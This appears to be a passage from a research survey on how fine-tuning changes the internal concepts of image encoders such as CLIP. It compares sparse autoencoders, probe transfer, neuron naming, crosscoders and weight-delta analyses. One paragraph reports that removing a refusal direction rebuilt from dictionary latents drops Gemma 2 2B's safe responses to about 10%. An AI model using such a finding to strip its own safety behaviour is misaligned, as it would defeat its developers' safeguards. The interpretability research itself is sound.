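A rotation alone could raise FVU above 1 and lower the overlap, but it would leave CKA at 1. Fine-tuning lowered CKA to 0.40, so it must have changed how the images are arranged relative to one another.

Uneven stretching can lower CKA without adding or removing a concept. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) proves that CKA generally changes when a transformation scales some directions more than others. Suppose a model has 100 uncorrelated directions with equal variance, and adaptation multiplies ten of them by six. CKA falls to 0.39, even though all 100 directions carry the same information as before. Classifier training might well have this effect, since it rewards strengthening the directions that separate the classes.

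A shift in the average embedding is another possibility, and it would affect FVU more than CKA. The autoencoder in this study, as Morelli and colleagues define it, has no offset term, so its latents have to reconstruct the average as well as the differences between images. If fine-tuning added the same vector to every embedding, the part of it that the dictionary fails to reconstruct would need a squared length of roughly 1.06 times the variance to take FVU from 0.22 to 1.28. CKA subtracts the average first, so it would largely miss such a shift. (Not entirely, because Morelli and colleagues scaled the embeddings to length one before computing CKA. They ran the autoencoder on unscaled embeddings.)

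The low CKA and the high FVU could therefore have different causes. One could easily test for a shift by replacing the fine-tuned model's average embedding with the base model's before applying the dictionary. If FVU fell most of the way back to 0.22, most of the apparent collapse would come from a constant offset shared by all images. Testing for a rotation would take a little more work, such as checking whether a classifier trained on one model's embeddings transfers to the other's.

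Older theoretical work gives reasons to expect fine-tuning to change a representation unevenly. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed that fine-tuning a two-layer linear network changes its response to the kinds of variation found in the training data but not to other kinds. They call this feature distortion.

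A small example shows how fine-tuning can cause errors on images unlike those in the training set. Suppose a model takes two numbers from each image, multiplies each by its own feature weight, adds the results and multiplies that total by a final weight. Every weight starts at 1. The correct output is twice the sum of the two numbers, but the second number is zero in every training image. A linear probe can change only the final weight and raises it to 2, which gives the correct output for every image. Fine-tuning raises the final weight and the first feature weight together until each is √2, since their product is then 2. The second feature weight stays at 1 because it is always multiplied by zero during training. For an image whose numbers are 0 and 1, the fine-tuned model therefore outputs about 1.41 instead of 2.

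The second feature is still there, but the model is less accurate on it than the linear probe would be, because the final weight now suits the stretched first feature. Across ten datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning was on average 2 points more accurate than a linear probe on images like the training data, but 7 points less accurate on images from a different distribution.

They also found that fine-tuning changed the features of images similar to the training data more than those of other images. Morelli and colleagues both fine-tuned and measured drift on ImageNet, where one would expect the most drift. It might have been smaller on, say, satellite photographs.

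### What the fine-tuned model can still recognise

If fine-tuning had erased most of CLIP's concepts, the model should have become much worse at tasks that depend on them. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues tested this with linear probes in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023). They trained one probe on the base model's embeddings of a dataset and another on the fine-tuned model's, then compared their accuracy, calling a drop "concept forgetting". Because each model gets its own probe, rotating, shifting or moderately stretching the embeddings makes little difference to the result.

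They applied the test to CLIP ViT-B/16 after full fine-tuning on ImageNet, the same model and task as in the drift measurements but a separate training run. Average accuracy across textures, satellite images, traffic signs, aerial scenes and house numbers fell by 2.92 points. The loss is real, but hard to reconcile with the erasure of 80% of the model's concepts.

How much accuracy a model loses on other datasets depends heavily on the new task. With the smaller ViT-B/32, fine-tuning on EuroSAT lowered average accuracy on other datasets by 5.72 points, and fine-tuning on house numbers lowered it by 11.12. Training on a narrow dataset may do less to preserve distinctions that matter elsewhere. Within each model family that Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet, the larger versions forgot less.

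Probes can also understate the loss of concepts. If the latent for stripes disappears, a probe may still recognise a striped texture from something correlated with stripes, and its accuracy will hardly change. A 3-point drop shows that the embeddings kept nearly all the information needed for these five tasks, but not that 97% of the concepts survived.

A second result is harder to square with wholesale change, because it involves no new training at all. Morelli and colleagues report how well encoders fine-tuned on ImageNet classify other datasets when scored against CLIP's original text embeddings. For standard fine-tuning, average accuracy over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech101 and STL10 was 83.1%, compared with 86.7% for base CLIP. (They took the fine-tuned model's results from earlier work, so this too is a different training run.)

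If fine-tuning had rotated the embeddings arbitrarily, the original class vectors would have stopped matching them and accuracy would have fallen to near chance. So the parts of the embedding that separate these classes must have stayed roughly where they were. Much of the drift may lie in directions that these class vectors barely use, or in shifts and stretches that don't change which class scores highest. The test is fairly easy, though, because many of the classes in these datasets also appear in ImageNet.

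WiSE-FT is a third reason not to equate changed latents with lost abilities. On a typical image, more than a third of the base model's active latents are no longer active, even by the more generous definition of overlap, and FVU is 0.65. Yet the averaged model is more accurate than base CLIP on ImageNet and on all four ImageNet variants that Morelli and colleagues tested. On ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renditions, accuracy was 77.7% for base CLIP, 71.3% after standard fine-tuning and 78.7% with WiSE-FT.

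WiSE-FT also stays closer to base CLIP (CKA 0.83) than a simple average of the two models' embeddings does (CKA 0.67). Morelli and colleagues conclude that averaging weights preserves the original geometry better than averaging embeddings. The comparison may not be quite fair, because an average of embeddings leans towards whichever model's embeddings vary more. If fine-tuning spread the embeddings out, the fine-tuned model would dominate the average even at equal weight.

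### Why the prompt-learning result does not carry over

Lim and colleagues argued that prompt learning reuses existing concepts, on the assumption that CLIP's dictionary also describes the prompted model. After standard fine-tuning on ImageNet, the dictionary no longer describes the model, so counts of the old latents would be poor evidence about the new model's concepts.

Fine-tuning that updates the weights may still reuse the original concepts. The probe results suggest that much of the original information survives, and fine-tuning could well be drawing on it. But we can't establish reuse by applying the base dictionary without checking that it still fits the fine-tuned model.

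The original dictionary can still fit well when training is free to change every weight in the encoder. With the L2 penalty, FVU rose only from 0.22 to 0.23. How far the activations move seems to matter more than how many parameters training adjusts. The LoRA study also suggests this, since the generic dictionary became unreliable on images unlike ImageNet even though low-rank updates restrict how the weights can change.

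Anyone who wants to reuse a dictionary can test whether it still fits the adapted model before interpreting any latents. The test runs the adapted model on images from the domain where it will be used, compares FVU with the base model's, and measures how much accuracy falls when reconstructions replace the activations. If the results are bad, the latents can't be trusted as a description of the adapted model. A good result is weaker evidence, because adaptation can put new information into an old direction that the dictionary still reconstructs perfectly. Morelli and colleagues turned this test into a training method, SAE-FT, which penalises changes that the base dictionary can't reconstruct, to keep the dictionary usable.

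## Telling a rotated concept from a new one

A rotated concept and a new one can both fit the base model's dictionary poorly, so researchers need other ways to compare the models. They can train a simple classifier for a known concept on one model and apply it to the other, name each neuron before and after adaptation, or train a new dictionary on both models at once.

### Moving a probe between models

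To tell a rotated concept from a new one, a researcher can train two linear probes on images labelled for the concept, one using the base model's activations at a chosen layer and the other using the adapted model's. If only the adapted model's probe works on images not used to train them, the concept is new to that layer. If both work, the concept was already there, and the researcher can test each probe on the other model's activations. A probe that works in its own model but fails in the other suggests that the concept's direction has changed.

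In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) ran this test on DINOv3 after fine-tuning it to recognise individual gorillas in the wild. The training loss pulls together the embeddings of photographs of the same animal and pushes apart those of different animals, without labels for sex or age. At each layer, they averaged an image's tokens into one vector of 768 numbers and trained probes to tell males from females and adults from younger animals. They tested the probes on gorillas absent from the training data of both the probes and the fine-tuned model.

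They scored each probe by its AUROC, which for sex is the chance that the probe ranks a random image of a male above a random image of a female. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Probes on the fine-tuned model's best layer scored 0.91 for sex and 0.89 for age. Probes on stock DINOv3 did about as well on sex, so fine-tuning had not created that concept.

The probes' directions did change. The cosine similarity between the two models' probes for sex fell from about 0.95 in the first layer to 0.25 in the last. Two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so the last-layer probes were still related.

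A low cosine between two probes doesn't prove that the concept has moved. For example, two numbers in the activation might both be 1 for males and 0 for females. A probe that uses only the first and a probe that uses only the second have a cosine of 0, yet each works perfectly in both models. Because cosine was not enough, Nolting and colleagues also swapped the probes.

The swapped probes worked well through most of the network but got worse near the output. Age followed a similar pattern, except that transfer in the middle layers worked better in one direction than the other. This could happen if fine-tuning strengthened one of two redundant signs of age. A probe trained on the fine-tuned model might rely on the stronger sign, which could be too faint to detect in the stock model, while the sign that the stock probe used would still be present in both.

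Near the output, sex was readable in both models but no longer in quite the same way. A constant shift can't explain this, because adding the same vector to every activation changes all of a probe's scores by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. That leaves rotation or uneven stretching. One could separate these by fitting a pure rotation from one model's activations to the other's on some of the images, then testing the rotated probe on the rest.

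Nolting and colleagues found similar AUROCs for the stock and fine-tuned models. This fits a change in these concepts' directions in the late layers better than a move between layers, although the paper describes fine-tuning as relocating the concepts across the network.

To check whether the fine-tuned model uses the sex direction, they also added it to the activations at an intermediate layer and looked at which other gorillas became the closest matches. A moderate push switched 24% of the images to a match of the opposite sex, compared with under 4% for random directions. The test excluded other photographs of the same gorilla, because those cluster too tightly for steering to change the match. It therefore shows that sex affects which gorillas the model represents as similar, but not that it affects ordinary identification much. Without the same experiment on stock DINOv3, it also can't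 show that this use of the concept is new.

Probe transfer can only test concepts that someone has thought of and labelled. A large image model could easily have learned about sex and age before it was fine-tuned on gorillas. If fine-tuning created a new concept, it was more likely a detail that distinguishes individual gorillas, such as nose shape, which no probe tested for.

The evidence on sex also comes from only 21 adult animals, although the test set has many photographs. Some probes may have relied on a shortcut. In pictures of females nursing an infant, part of the evidence for "female" came from the infant. A probe that relies on infants could transfer well because both models represent infants, regardless of what happened to the concept of sex.

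### Naming neurons before and after

Naming neurons doesn't require labelled images, so it can cover a whole network. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) used CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to name the neurons of a vision model, including CLIP itself. They ran 113,305 everyday images through each model and found the ones that activated each neuron most. They then used CLIP to score how well each of 20,000 common English words matched those images, giving lower scores to words that match almost any image. The highest-scoring word became the neuron's name.

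Because many neurons have no clear name, Dorszewski and colleagues kept only those whose score was above the average for their layer, about 320 of the 768 in each layer. They counted the different names and sorted them into categories such as colours, textures, objects and living things.

The study compared three vision transformers (CLIP, DINOv2 and a model pretrained on labelled images) before and after fine-tuning them to identify 200 bird species or classify eight types of blood cell under a microscope. On both tasks, fine-tuning reduced the number of distinct names given to neurons in the late layers. After training on blood cells, more neurons had names for colours and textures, and fewer had names for living things, objects or activities. After training on birds, names for colours also became more common. Names for living things rose only slightly on average, but they increased sharply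 in CLIP's late layers and hardly changed in the other two models.

Dorszewski and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning shifts a model towards concepts relevant to the task and makes it forget others. That may be true, but the names assigned to a model's concepts can change even if the model has neither gained nor lost a concept.

The number of names could fall even if fine-tuning taught the model to make more distinctions. The cut-off keeps roughly the same number of neurons in every layer, so fewer names means that more neurons share a name. Even before fine-tuning, 19 neurons in the first layer of one model were named "green". If 40 neurons each learned to respond to a different kind of warbler, CLIP-Dissect might name them all "bird", and the number of names would fall.

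The images used for naming are another problem because they come from general collections, not from microscopes. A neuron that learned to detect one type of stained blood cell would be named after whichever everyday pictures activated it, and that name might well be "purple". Some of the apparent shift towards colours could therefore come from new cell detectors with misleading names.

Rotation can change the names too. After the 90-degree rotation in the fire truck example, the neuron that had measured ladders would measure red paint and get a new name, even though the model would still have the same information.

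Naming the same model twice, with a different half of the image collection each time, would show how many names change without any adaptation. Using blood cell images for the naming would help with the second problem, though CLIP may not know the right words for them. Even then, a new name would only be a hint about where to look, and showing that the concept is new would still require a probe on the base model.

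### One dictionary for both models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It reads both models' activations on the same input and produces a single set of latent strengths hⱼ. Each latent then has two directions, dⱼᴮ for rebuilding the base model's activation and dⱼᴬ for the adapted model's:

ẑᴮ = Σⱼ hⱼ dⱼᴮ + bᴮ  and  ẑᴬ = Σⱼ hⱼ dⱼᴬ + bᴬ

The original version minimises

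‖zᴮ − ẑᴮ‖² + ‖zᴬ − ẑᴬ‖² + λ Σⱼ hⱼ (‖dⱼᴮ‖ + ‖dⱼᴬ‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors, and the third is the sparsity penalty. If a latent is useful for only one model, the penalty pushes its direction in the other model towards zero length. Researchers can therefore classify latents by comparing the two lengths. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use the score

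rⱼ = ½ [1 + (‖dⱼᴬ‖ − ‖dⱼᴮ‖) / max(‖dⱼᴬ‖, ‖dⱼᴮ‖)]

They treat a latent as shared if its score is between 0.4 and 0.6, as specific to the base model if the score is below 0.1, and as specific to the adapted model if the score is above 0.9.

Crosscoders can handle rotation because the two directions don't have to agree. For the rotated fire truck, a crosscoder could learn one latent for red paint with the base direction (1, 0) and the adapted direction (0, 1). Both have length one, so the latent counts as shared, and the cosine of 0 between them reveals the rotation. In an ideal crosscoder, the possible changes would look like this:

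| Change to a concept | Score rⱼ | Cosine between its two directions |
|---|---|---|
| None, or remapping only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Twice as strong on every image | 0.75 | 1 |
| Rotation by 90° | 0.5 | 0 |
| New concept | 1 | No base direction |
| Loss | 0 | No adapted direction |

Real crosscoders do find shared latents whose directions differ between the two models. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared an Anthropic language model with a fine-tuned version of it. Most shared latents had a cosine near 1, but some had much lower values, including negative ones. The researchers interpret these low-cosine latents as the same features used differently. In their simulations with known concepts, larger rotations produced more low cosines, as expected.

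A crosscoder gives each latent only one strength per input for both models, so a single latent can't represent a concept that fires on one set of images in the base model and on a different set after adaptation. The crosscoder has to divide such a concept among several latents, some of which may appear to belong to only one model.

### False differences from the sparsity penalty

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the original loss can make a shared concept look specific to the adapted model.

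They call one of them complete shrinkage. As in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the penalty lowers a concept's contribution by λ/2, or to zero if its strength is below λ/2, but a crosscoder does this separately for each model. With λ = 1, a concept with strength 0.45 in the base model and 0.9 in the adapted model gets contributions of 0 and 0.4. Its score is then 1, as if it were new, instead of the accurate 0.75, although adaptation only doubled its strength.

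The other is latent decoupling, in which the base model's version of a concept ends up in different latents from the fine-tuned model's version. Suppose red paint is present at strength 3 and all directions have length one. A single shared latent has a penalty of λ × 3 × (1 + 1) = 6λ. Two separate latents, one for each model, have a penalty of 3λ + 3λ = 6λ, so sharing a latent does not lower the loss. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly model-specific latents, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

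To detect these errors, they developed a test called latent scaling. It takes a latent that seems specific to the adapted model and finds the multiple β of its contribution that best fits the base model's activations:

β = argmin Σ ‖β hⱼ dⱼᴬ − zᴮ‖²

They divide the base model's value by the corresponding value for the adapted model. A ratio near 0 means that the latent explains little in the base model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both models. Repeating the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its error shows which problem occurred, because shrinkage leaves the missing concept in the error, while decoupling puts it in the reconstruction.

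They applied the test to Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and to the version Google trained as a chat assistant. In the original crosscoder, 3,176 latents seemed specific to the chat model, but most failed the test.

They then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of inputs and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK doesn't penalise the length of a direction, so it doesn't force a weak base direction to zero. It also discourages splitting a concept across two latents when one would do, because it limits how many latents can be active. Most of the chat-specific latents in this version passed the test.

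An intervention gave similar results. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 highest-scoring latents from each crosscoder and added subsets of them to the base model's activations. They then ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, adding the higher-scoring half closed 50% of this gap over the first nine words or word fragments of a reply, while adding the lower-scoring half closed 6%. In the original crosscoder, a high score didn't identify the latents that were important for closing the gap.

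Over full replies, adding all the latents closed 59% of the gap, but adding the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. A change in behaviour can therefore come largely from activations outside the latents a researcher inspects.

Passing latent scaling also doesn't show that a concept is new, because the test checks for the concept in the base model along the adapted model's direction. If fine-tuning rotated a concept by 90 degrees and the crosscoder split it into two latents, β could be close to zero, and the test would mislabel an old concept as specific to the adapted model. Comparing which inputs activate the base-specific and adapted-specific latents would help catch such pairs. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish new latents from existing ones that have started to activate in different situations.

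The cut-off is also fairly loose. A score of 0.9 allows the base direction to be up to a fifth as long as the adapted one. A linear probe might easily detect a concept at a fifth of its later strength, in which case adaptation only reweighted the concept.

### Finding small changes

Crosscoders can also miss real differences. A shared latent reduces the error in both models, so when latents are limited, it is usually more useful than one that reduces the error in only one model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that model-specific latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. In their simulations, this happened when the dictionary was small compared with the number of true concepts. Reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared concepts, at a reduced penalty, made the model-specific ones easier to interpret.

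*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) went further and reserved separate groups of latents for each model. On artificial data with known concepts, this found more of the model-specific concepts but usually also produced more false ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider that a good trade for safety audits, where missing a real difference is worse than checking a false one. The method is less suited to deciding whether adaptation creates concepts, because the reserved latents will contain something even if adaptation created none.

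Their check on real models does allow for rotation. They fitted a linear map from one language model's activations to another's and used it to translate a latent's direction from the first model to the second. They then pushed each model along its version of the direction and had a third model judge whether the effects were similar. If the effect doesn't transfer even with the linear map, rotation is an unlikely explanation.

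Delta-Crosscoder targets the small changes left by narrow fine-tuning. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, kept BatchTopK and added a term for the difference between the models' activations:

‖(zᴬ − zᴮ) − Σⱼ hⱼ (dⱼᴬ − dⱼᴮ)‖²

The sum covers only the 80% of latents that they set aside for differences, so the shared latents can't absorb the change. They tested it on ten language models with known fine-tuning, such as one trained to believe that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes. They found at least one latent that affected the trained behaviour in all ten models, compared with four to six for earlier crosscoders. As a control, they compared two identical copies of a model, and no latent stood out as specific to either copy.

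Steering the base model along these latents often produced the trained behaviour. For example, the base model normally rejected the claim about ovens but accepted it when steered. Kassem and colleagues take such results as a sign that the capability for at least some of the behaviours was already present but inactive. However, steering only shows that the base model's later layers respond to the direction. It doesn't show that the base model ever produces that direction from an input, as it would have to for the concept to be readable before fine-tuning.

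Fully fine-tuned CLIP would be a different test because its activations change a lot. A large rotation would make zᴬ − zᴮ large for every image and could fill the reserved latents with old concepts. Each old concept's two directions would still have similar lengths, so the score should identify it as shared, but few reserved latents might be left for new concepts.

### Reuse and new directions in language models

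Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim of concept reuse in *Feature Drift*. They trained autoencoders on six base language models and applied them to the chat versions. Switching from ordinary text to conversations raised the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by about 5%, and also switching to the chat model added another 2–3%. Yet where the two models' activations differed most, only 10–50% of the active latents were the same. They conclude that chat training recombines existing concepts by changing when those concepts activate.

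Galichin and colleagues' main example is refusal of harmful requests in Gemma 2 2B. Earlier work had found a single direction that controls refusal in chat models, and they tried to rebuild it from the 64 latents in the base dictionary that most strongly distinguished harmful from harmless requests in the chat model. Removing the rebuilt direction reduced the share of safe responses from 100% to about 10%, as removing the original did. Latents chosen by their activity in the base model worked much less well, and only five of the 64 were in both sets.

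This is good evidence that directions from the base dictionary can control refusal. But the rebuilt direction had a cosine of only 0.51 with the original, so about three-quarters of the original's squared length is unexplained, and some of that could be new. The method also uses a fixed dictionary, so information that fine-tuning had added to an old direction would look like reuse.

Minder and colleagues studied the same pair of models and found several chat-specific latents for refusal. The two results could describe the same change, though they seem to conflict. If old latents begin to fire together on harmful requests, a dictionary trained on the base model shows familiar latents in a new situation. A crosscoder, which gives each latent a single strength shared by both models, may represent the new pattern as a separate latent. One could test whether a concept is new by training a probe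 on the base model to predict when the chat model's refusal latents will fire.

Wang and colleagues found new directions after low-rank updates and argue that these explain why the adapted models did well on the training domain but transferred poorly to others. Concentrating the updates in the layers where the new directions appeared improved results both within and across domains. This suggests that those layers matter, but not that the information in them was new.

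Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, also argues that low-rank updates use directions that the base dictionary doesn't capture well. The study trained autoencoders on the difference between the activations of Gemma 2 9B before and after the update. On average, the directions they learned had a cosine of about 0.07 with their closest match in the base dictionary. The closest of 16,384 random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions would also have a cosine of about 0.07. The paper instead compares its result with about zero, which is the expected cosine for a single pair of random directions.

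The new dictionary therefore matched the old one about as well as random directions would. The update may have used unrelated directions, or many of the new latents may have stayed close to their random starting points because training rarely used them. Counting how many latents ever fire would help distinguish these explanations.

On balance, the evidence from language models suggests that chat training and similar changes reuse existing concepts rather than create new ones. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reports, also using crosscoders, that training on reasoning repurposes shared features and suppresses some that only the base model has. These results may not apply to a heavily fine-tuned image encoder, because chat training barely affected the fit of the base model's dictionary, whereas full fine-tuning on ImageNet made CLIP's dictionary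 fit worse than predicting the average.

### Crosscoders for vision encoders

No published study seems to have used a crosscoder to compare CLIP before and after adaptation, although *Prisma* (2025), an open-source toolkit, supports training crosscoders on vision transformers. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) studies a related question by comparing stages in the training of a model that takes both images and text, but it examines changes in the language model rather than the image encoder.

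The closest vision study, *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026), uses crosscoders to follow a vision transformer's features as the model learns the ten categories of small photographs in CIFAR-10, a few at a time. This setup differs from adapting a large pretrained model, but the paper's framework helps explain when a rotation is harmless.

If all the features in a layer rotate together, the angles between them stay the same. The next layer may misread them at first, but retraining it can recover everything. If one feature rotates towards another, they start to interfere. Masip and colleagues measure how much room a feature has to itself as

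Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

where φᵢ is the vector for feature i and the sum includes feature i itself. For two features of length one at right angles, C is 1 for each. At 60 degrees, it falls to 0.8, and later layers can't undo that loss.

Their simplified model predicts that features inactive on the new task will mostly stay where they are, unless the training method shrinks all weights. The features most at risk are those that both tasks use to support different answers. In a CLIP model adapted to birds, the latents for vehicles might therefore survive better than a latent for water whose role has to change.

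For adapted CLIP, a researcher could use a crosscoder, trained with BatchTopK on images from the target task, to identify latents that seem specific to the adapted model. For each latent, they would train a linear probe on the base model's activations at the same layer to predict how strongly the latent fires, then test the probe on new images. If the predictions are accurate, the information was already in that layer, whether or not adaptation rotated it. If they are inaccurate despite plenty of training images, the concept is probably new to that layer. Nobody would have to label the images, because the latent's activations provide the labels.

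## Which weight updates carry the new behaviour

Comparisons of activations depend on which images one runs through the two models. Comparing the weights directly avoids this. The fine-tuning delta is the tuned weights minus the pretrained weights,

Δθ = θ_ft − θ₀

and it contains everything that training changed. The hard part is working out what the change means and which parts of it matter. It is easy to confuse three claims about an update: that it looks meaningful, that the new behaviour needs it, and that it is enough to produce the behaviour. In CLIP, these often come apart.

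### Describing weights in words

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, introduced SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), which describes CLIP's attention weights in words. Each attention step has several heads working in parallel, 16 per layer in the large ViT-L/14 version. A head adds to token i

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_VO

where the head's query and key (QK) weights determine the attention aᵢⱼ that token i pays to token j. The value-output (VO) matrix W_VO, the product of the head's value and output weights, determines what information moves.

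SITH applies a singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into simple terms:

W_VO = Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

Each term reads one direction, uₖ, from the incoming token and writes another, vₖ, into the residual stream. The singular value σₖ sets the strength. In ViT-L/14, each head has 64 such terms.

To label a write direction, SITH projects it into CLIP's shared image-text space and approximates it with a few concepts from a list of 1.35 million. It adds the concepts one at a time, favouring those that account for what is still unexplained and resemble the ones already chosen. In one head of the last layer, the five strongest write directions all received colour labels, starting with red, purple and blue.

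Because of the preference for similar concepts, the labels may be more coherent than the directions they describe. An intervention gives better evidence that the labels are meaningful. When Gentile and colleagues set the strength of every direction labelled as a background or location to zero, accuracy on the hardest group of Waterbirds images rose from 47.9% to 70.6%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy slightly.

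They then tuned ViT-L/14 on flowers, pets and birds, using both full and low-rank updates, and the write directions barely moved. When they decomposed the weight change, most of its directions had labels that a language model judged relevant to the new task, such as "alpine flowers" and "english bulldog". They conclude that fine-tuning mostly reweights a stable set of directions rather than learning new features.

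The measurements don't fully support that claim. Their similarity score weights each direction by its singular values, so a weak new direction hardly affects it. They also don't report how much the singular values changed, and reweighting here would mean a change in those values. They trained only the VO weights of the last four layers, so the experiment can't show what fine-tuning does elsewhere in the network.

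The stability under low-rank updates also doesn't always hold. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that low-rank updates introduce strong new singular directions that full fine-tuning doesn't.

### What an overlap of 0.9993 leaves open

In *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, Liao, Bao and Cao (2026) tuned the last six of ViT-L/14's 24 layers to recognise thirteen patterns in synthetic financial charts. Accuracy rose from 13.6% to 98.5%. The class vectors stayed fixed, so the whole gain had to come from changes in the image embedding.

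Tuning changed the heads' VO matrices by only about 1% of their size. The overlap between each head's eight strongest directions before and after tuning averaged 0.9993, where 1 means they span the same subspace. This corresponds to a rotation of roughly two degrees.

So the strongest effects of these heads hardly changed, but training could still have added a weaker new one. Suppose a head copies red paint with strength 10 and ladders with strength 5, and does not copy siren lights. Training adds a term that copies siren lights with strength 0.5. The two strongest directions are unchanged, so their overlap with the originals is 1, and the matrix has changed by only 4.5%, but the head now copies the one feature that separates a fire truck from a red pickup carrying a ladder.

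The head's input tokens must already have contained readable information about the siren lights. That information could still be new to the class token, and therefore to the image embedding.

*Towards Continual Learning* (2026) bases a training method on this possibility. It keeps the strongest singular directions of each weight matrix fixed and trains only the weaker ones. Because the strongest directions can't change, their overlap before and after training doesn't measure how much the model has learned.

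One would also expect a high overlap from a small update. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, found that the leading directions in language and vision models changed little mainly because the updates were small. A second reason was that some large updates pointed along the old directions.

Fine-tuning sometimes causes larger changes. In *Reuse or Relearn?*, Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026) measured how much the 32 strongest directions in whole weight matrices overlapped before and after fine-tuning. The overlap stayed close to 1 when they tuned CLIP and two other vision models on everyday images, but averaged about 0.54 for models pretrained on satellite data and tuned on satellite tasks. Random updates of the same size disturbed the strongest directions far less than fine-tuning did, so the size of the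 update alone doesn't explain the rotation. They also warn that a high overlap can mean a model has adapted too little, though the accuracy on Charts rules that out in that case.

### Forty-one readable heads, then none

Liao and colleagues used their own version of SITH's readout to compare the delta's two strongest write directions in each head with financial phrases. They called a head coherent if at least one of its two directions passed two tests. First, a financial phrase had to be among the ten phrases that best rebuilt the direction, in competition with about 1,100 other phrases. Second, the direction had to match a financial phrase more closely than 99.9% of random directions did.

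On Charts, 41 of the 96 heads passed. In the pretrained weights, only one direction passed, and its label was ambiguous because "head and shoulders" is both a chart pattern and a kind of portrait. Small changes to the weights had therefore produced many directions that could not be read as finance before.

The most informative control repeated the training with the same images and settings but with generic captions instead of financial ones. The training loss still dropped to 0.037, so the model had presumably learned to tell the charts apart, but the number of coherent heads fell from 41 to zero.

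This is good evidence that the readout doesn't give every update financial labels, but it also shows that the labels depend on the captions. Training pulls the image embeddings towards the text embeddings of the correct classes, so the update tends to point towards whatever text the researchers chose. Both models probably had to detect much the same visual patterns, but only one model's update had directions that match financial words. A readable label therefore doesn't establish that the model learned a new visual feature, because the update may only connect an old feature to a new caption. An update can also teach a model to recognise something without having a readable label.

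The labels also match the directions only weakly and miss some patterns. Each selected direction had a similarity of 0.148 to 0.192 with its best phrase, so the phrase accounts for about 2–4% of the direction's squared length. The selected directions covered eight of the thirteen chart patterns, yet the tuned model made only 12 mistakes on 780 images (60 per pattern), so it must have recognised at least 80% of the images of every pattern.

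Part of the gap may come from reading only two directions per head, which leaves the rest of the update unlabelled. These two are sensible ones to read first because, according to *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026), fine-tuning updates are much more concentrated in their strongest directions than noise is.

### Reversion and retention

To find out what an update does, Liao and colleagues edited the weights in two ways. Reversion starts with the tuned model and returns one group of weights, C, to its pretrained values. Retention keeps the updates to C and returns all the others. If A is accuracy, then

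necessity(C) = A(tuned) − A(C reverted)

recovery(C) = [A(only C retained) − A(base)] / [A(tuned) − A(base)]

Retention resembles the "grafting" in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023), a search for a small set of fine-tuned weights that reproduces most of the gain from fine-tuning when copied into the pretrained model.

On Charts, the VO updates alone gave 82.2% accuracy, recovering (82.2 − 13.6)/(98.5 − 13.6), or 81%, of the gain. Reverting all of them left accuracy at 98.5%, so their effect would not have shown up in a reversion test alone.

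The same pattern was stronger in each layer's feed-forward network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Reverting its updates lowered performance by 1.4 points, while keeping only those updates recovered 99% of the gain. The two recoveries overlap, as they did for MaPLe's text and image prompts.

Liao and colleagues repeated the tests on three standard datasets, and on one of them with the smaller ViT-B/16 as well:

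| Setting | Accuracy before → after tuning (%) | Cost of reverting VO (points) | Cost of reverting MLP (points) | Gain recovered by VO alone (%) | Gain recovered by MLP alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 13.6 → 98.5 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 81 | 99 |
| Flowers102 | 78.7 → 99.0 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 55 | 86 |
| EuroSAT | 47.0 → 97.7 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 87 | 96 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 31.1 → 74.3 | 6.1 | 12.7 | 43 | 68 |
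| Flowers102 (ViT-B/16) | 69.7 → 97.4 | 3.0 | 12.4 | 44 | 81 |

VO updates alone recovered 43–87% of the gain, and MLP updates alone recovered 68–99%. Liao and colleagues had predicted that VO updates would recover at most 25%, but report that these updates recovered more than that in all five settings.

The sufficiency test measures the VO updates in combination with CLIP's pretrained weights, so an 81% recovery doesn't mean that the updates contain 81% of what the model needs to read a chart. Neither test distinguishes a new concept from a reweighted one.

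### Why removing an update can cost nothing

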